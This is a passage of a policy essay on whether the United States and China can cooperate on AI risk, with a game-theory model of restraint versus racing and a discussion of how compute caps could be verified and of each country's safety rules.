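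The two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) quotes Wang Zichen, of a Beijing think tank, who thought the emphasis on working-level contacts was an attempt to make stability more durable and institutionalized. Success would help, because the relationship currently depends heavily on the two countries' leaders.

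In September Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In November his treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. But the dialogue contains no commitment to slow AI development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026).

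Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports two descriptions he gave of the agreement. In one, humans would take part in "any" military decision. In the other, AI could not act alone in "major" military actions. An automatic gun that shoots down incoming missiles would seem to be covered by the first description but probably not by the second.

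China's account of the meeting, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention a military agreement. It says Xi called on the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither side had explained how the agreement would work. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in foreign data centres that Chinese companies could rent.

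The two governments have agreed on incident notices, plan to exchange test methods, and have announced a limit on military use in terms that only one of them has published. These steps refute the claim that their differences prevent all cooperation on AI risk. But the governments have not agreed to any cap, and their cooperation isn't yet concert-like restraint, because neither has given up anything it badly wanted.

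It is less clear that social or cultural differences explain why there is no cap. Trump's stated reason was leadership, a reason that would apply to any close competitor. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University gives a similar explanation in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), saying that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI as a means of competing.

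A defender of the argument could answer that Washington cares so much about leading because its rival is authoritarian. Americans would presumably worry less if the closest competitor were Britain. I think this is the best way to make Kupchan's conditions relevant again, and a simple game shows how much difference it could make.

### A worked game

Suppose each government decides once, without knowing the other's choice, whether to restrain itself or race. Each gets 4 if both restrain and 1 if both race. A government that races alone gets 3, and one that restrains alone gets 0. The numbers are invented, but they fit leaders who think a race would be bad for both countries and being left behind would be worse.

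Let *q* be the probability that the other side complies. Restraint is then worth 4*q* on average, and racing is worth 3*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + 2*q*. Restraint pays when:

4*q* > 1 + 2*q*, so *q* > 1/2

Without any verification, then, each government needs to think the other more likely than not to keep its word. That is a lot to expect when both have a record of breaking promises.

Now suppose inspectors catch a cheat in time 80% of the time, and the other side then races too, leaving both at 1. A government that restrains itself against a cheat gets 0.8 on average instead of 0. A government that cheats on a compliant rival gets 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3, or 1.4, instead of 3. Restraint now pays when:

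4*q* + 0.8(1 − *q*) > 1.4*q* + (1 − *q*), so *q* > 1/14

A government that thought its rival had a 90% chance of cheating would still do better to restrain itself.

The leaders may find racing alone more attractive than this. If racing alone is worth 5, which is more than mutual restraint, the game becomes a Prisoner's Dilemma, and restraint is never the better choice without verification. With 80% detection, each government needs to put the chance of the other's compliance at only 1/12. The table shows this threshold at several detection rates.

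| Chance of catching a cheat in time | If racing alone is worth 3 | If racing alone is worth 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | Restraint never pays |
| 25% | 33% | Restraint never pays |
| 50% | 20% | 33% |
| 80% | 7% | 8% |
| 95% | 2% | 2% |

Even mediocre inspection helps a good deal. But it doesn't guarantee restraint, because a government that is sure its rival will race should still race. The two sides also need a way to tell each other that they intend to comply, which regular meetings can provide.

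In this game, checks at home or a sense of kinship, two of Kupchan's conditions, might raise *q*, the confidence that the other side will comply. Good inspection reduces the confidence required, so it can partly replace these conditions.

The conditions could also change how bad it is to be left behind, and inspection is a less complete substitute for them here. Suppose American leaders believe that Chinese dominance in AI would be permanent and intolerable, so that restraining alone is worth −10. If racing alone is still worth 5 and detection is at 80%, the threshold rises from 1/12 to 1/2. Raising detection to 95% lowers the threshold to about 16%. Fear of the other side's political system therefore makes an agreement harder, because the two sides then need better inspection, but not impossible.

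The game leaves out false alarms. An inspection system with a 10% chance each year of wrongly reporting a breach has a 41% chance of doing so at least once in five years, and one such report could end the agreement.

### Whether inspectors could catch a cheat

Most proposals for a cap would limit the computing power used to train a model, because chips are easier to monitor than ideas. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips or more, only a few companies can make them, and the largest data centres use as much electricity as a city. The research group Epoch AI tracks many of these sites using satellite images and building permits. The remaining problem is finding out what the chips are used for.

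Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six largely independent ways to check whether states are following rules on large-scale AI development. One relies on security features inside AI chips, two on separate monitoring devices, and three on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. Baker and colleagues think states could eventually verify compliance this way, but many of the devices do not exist yet or have had no serious testing.

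Nobody has measured how often such methods would catch a cheat. If each of the six had only a 25% chance of catching one, and their failures were independent, at least one would succeed about 82% of the time. But their failures probably wouldn't be independent, because a government that has decided to cheat will try to defeat all six at once, and a secret site with loyal staff and no inspectors would escape most of them.

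Inspectors could do better at sites they know about. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes that chips save occasional snapshots of a model during training. Inspectors could then rerun selected parts of the training and check whether the results match what the developer declared. If a developer had falsified a tenth of its records, checking 16 of them at random would expose the falsification about 81% of the time. Inspectors would need to rerun the training at a site both sides trusted.

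Undeclared chips are a bigger problem. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because the American government does not know where the chips it restricts end up.

A single site with 140,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips running at 40% of their top speed could perform 10²⁶ operations, the threshold at which California's frontier AI law begins to apply, in about three weeks. The site would draw roughly 200 megawatts, so satellites would have a fair chance of spotting it, but inspectors would have to get inside quickly. The same chips spread over twenty ordinary-looking buildings would be much easier to hide but harder to use together.

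In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher and colleagues (2025) respond to this problem with very strict rules. They would have a coalition led by the United States and China monitor any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips, limit the size of training runs and ban some kinds of research. They believe the agreement would work if states adopted it today, but acknowledge that the political will does not exist and that better training methods could undermine the agreement.

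The worry about training methods is serious. Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated that the computing power needed to reach the same performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, a training run that required 80,000 chips would need only 10,000 two years later. A fixed cap would therefore allow more capable models every year, and lowering it would require a new negotiation each time.

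In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack and colleagues (2025) assume that states will try hard to cheat. They still find some verification approaches promising, though most need substantial research and engineering first. An 80% detection rate therefore looks plausible for very large training runs once inspectors have access and working equipment. It is not plausible today, and it may never be for small secret projects or limits on military use.

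### Where social order could matter more for AI than for missiles

Unlike missile silos, AI could change many people's livelihoods and how governments control their citizens, so compatible social orders might matter more for restraint over frontier AI than they did in the Cold War.

**Censorship and state control.** Chinese rules require public AI services to uphold "core socialist values". Under a 2024 technical standard, companies are to test their models with at least 2,000 questions and ensure that the models refuse at least 95% of those they should not answer. The forbidden topics include political ones, so what Chinese officials call a safety test is partly a test of censorship. The United States has a milder political test, as a July 2025 order requires language models bought by federal agencies to be ideologically neutral.

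This complicates shared testing but does not prevent it. American and Chinese specialists can compare methods for testing whether a model would help with a biological weapon without agreeing on what it should tell users about Tiananmen Square. A cap on frontier training would not threaten the party's control, because censoring posts and recognising faces require much less powerful systems. The party would have more to fear from letting its citizens freely use American models, but no arms-control agreement would require that.

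**Jobs and capital.** Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta together spent around $400 billion on capital projects in 2025, much of it for AI. A cap would reduce the value of that investment, and its owners have political influence. In August 2025, technology investors and an OpenAI executive backed a political fund with more than $100 million to oppose candidates who favoured strict AI regulation.

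This is a dominant group with the means to block an agreement, as Kupchan's account requires. But it would object to restraint even before the two societies integrated, and it would object just as strongly if the other country were Britain. Its opposition makes a cap harder to reach, but doesn't show that the difference between American and Chinese society is the obstacle.

The companies do not all want the same thing, either. According to ABC News, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI announced in September 2026 that they were slowing AI development. Anthropic's Dario Amodei warned at the same time that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead. A company already holding back should want its competitors under the same limit.

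Workers may come to want limits too. China's official unemployment rate for people aged 16 to 24, excluding students, reached 18.9% in August 2025, and its leaders would not welcome AI that pushed the rate much higher. But they also want the growth that AI may bring, and it is hard to predict which will matter more to them. If AI shifts income from labour to capital in both countries, it could change both social orders faster than industrialization changed those of the Concert's members.

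**Private laboratories and party-led firms.** An American president would probably need Congress to impose a lasting cap on private laboratories, which could challenge it in court. The Chinese Communist Party can give firms instructions without publishing them, so China could comply with a cap faster than the United States, or break it more easily in secret.

The difference matters most for inspection methods that depend on people. An Anthropic researcher resigned in protest over safety in September 2026, and American newspapers covered it. A Chinese engineer who revealed a secret government project would risk prison. Suppose the three people-based methods that Baker and colleagues describe each had a 25% chance of exposing an American breach and a 5% chance of exposing a Chinese one, while the three technical methods worked equally well in both countries. The overall chance of detecting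 a Chinese breach would be about 64%, compared with 82% for an American one.

In the game where racing alone is worth 5 and restraining alone is worth 0, this would raise how confident Washington needed to be that China would comply from about 7% to 14%. If being left behind were worth −10 instead of 0, the required confidence would rise from about 46% to 63%. So how much China's closed political system matters depends heavily on how much Americans fear being left behind.

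China and the United States have more to fear from inspections of their data centres than Argentina and Brazil had when they opened their nuclear plants to each other. Chinese data centres may hold surveillance records and military work, and American ones hold models that cost billions of dollars to develop and that a visitor could try to steal.

Monitoring devices that report only whether a site has broken the rules would reveal less than human visitors could learn, but each side would still have to trust the devices. In July 2025, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to answer questions about possible "backdoors" in its H20 chip, so they are unlikely to accept American monitoring features inside the chips they use. The two countries might have to design the equipment together or let each side take random samples apart. This obstacle comes more from suspicion than from differences in social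 order, and two capitalist democracies with rival armies would face a version of it.

### Safety rules in both countries

China and the United States have also begun to regulate some of the same dangers for their own reasons. China has required many public AI services to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms since 2023. A framework Chinese authorities published in September 2025 covers the danger that people could lose control of AI. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days.

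Companies' voluntary promises also overlap. In May 2024, the Chinese developer Zhipu AI joined American companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic in promising to set limits on the risks they would accept from their models. That December, seventeen Chinese companies made their own safety commitments, including a promise to test their models.

These rules make the first and third forms of restraint easier. If developers must report serious incidents to officials, those officials can share the reports through the new channel. Companies that already test their models also have methods to compare. The overlap is evidence of a shared fear, which Jervis thought a concert needed, although so far it is much weaker than the fear that 23 years of war had left in Europe by 1815.

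The American side of the overlap is insecure because SB 53 is a state law, and in December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with his policy. Neither SB 53 nor the Chinese rules limit how powerful a model a company may train, so negotiators who wanted a cap would have no domestic law in either country to build on.
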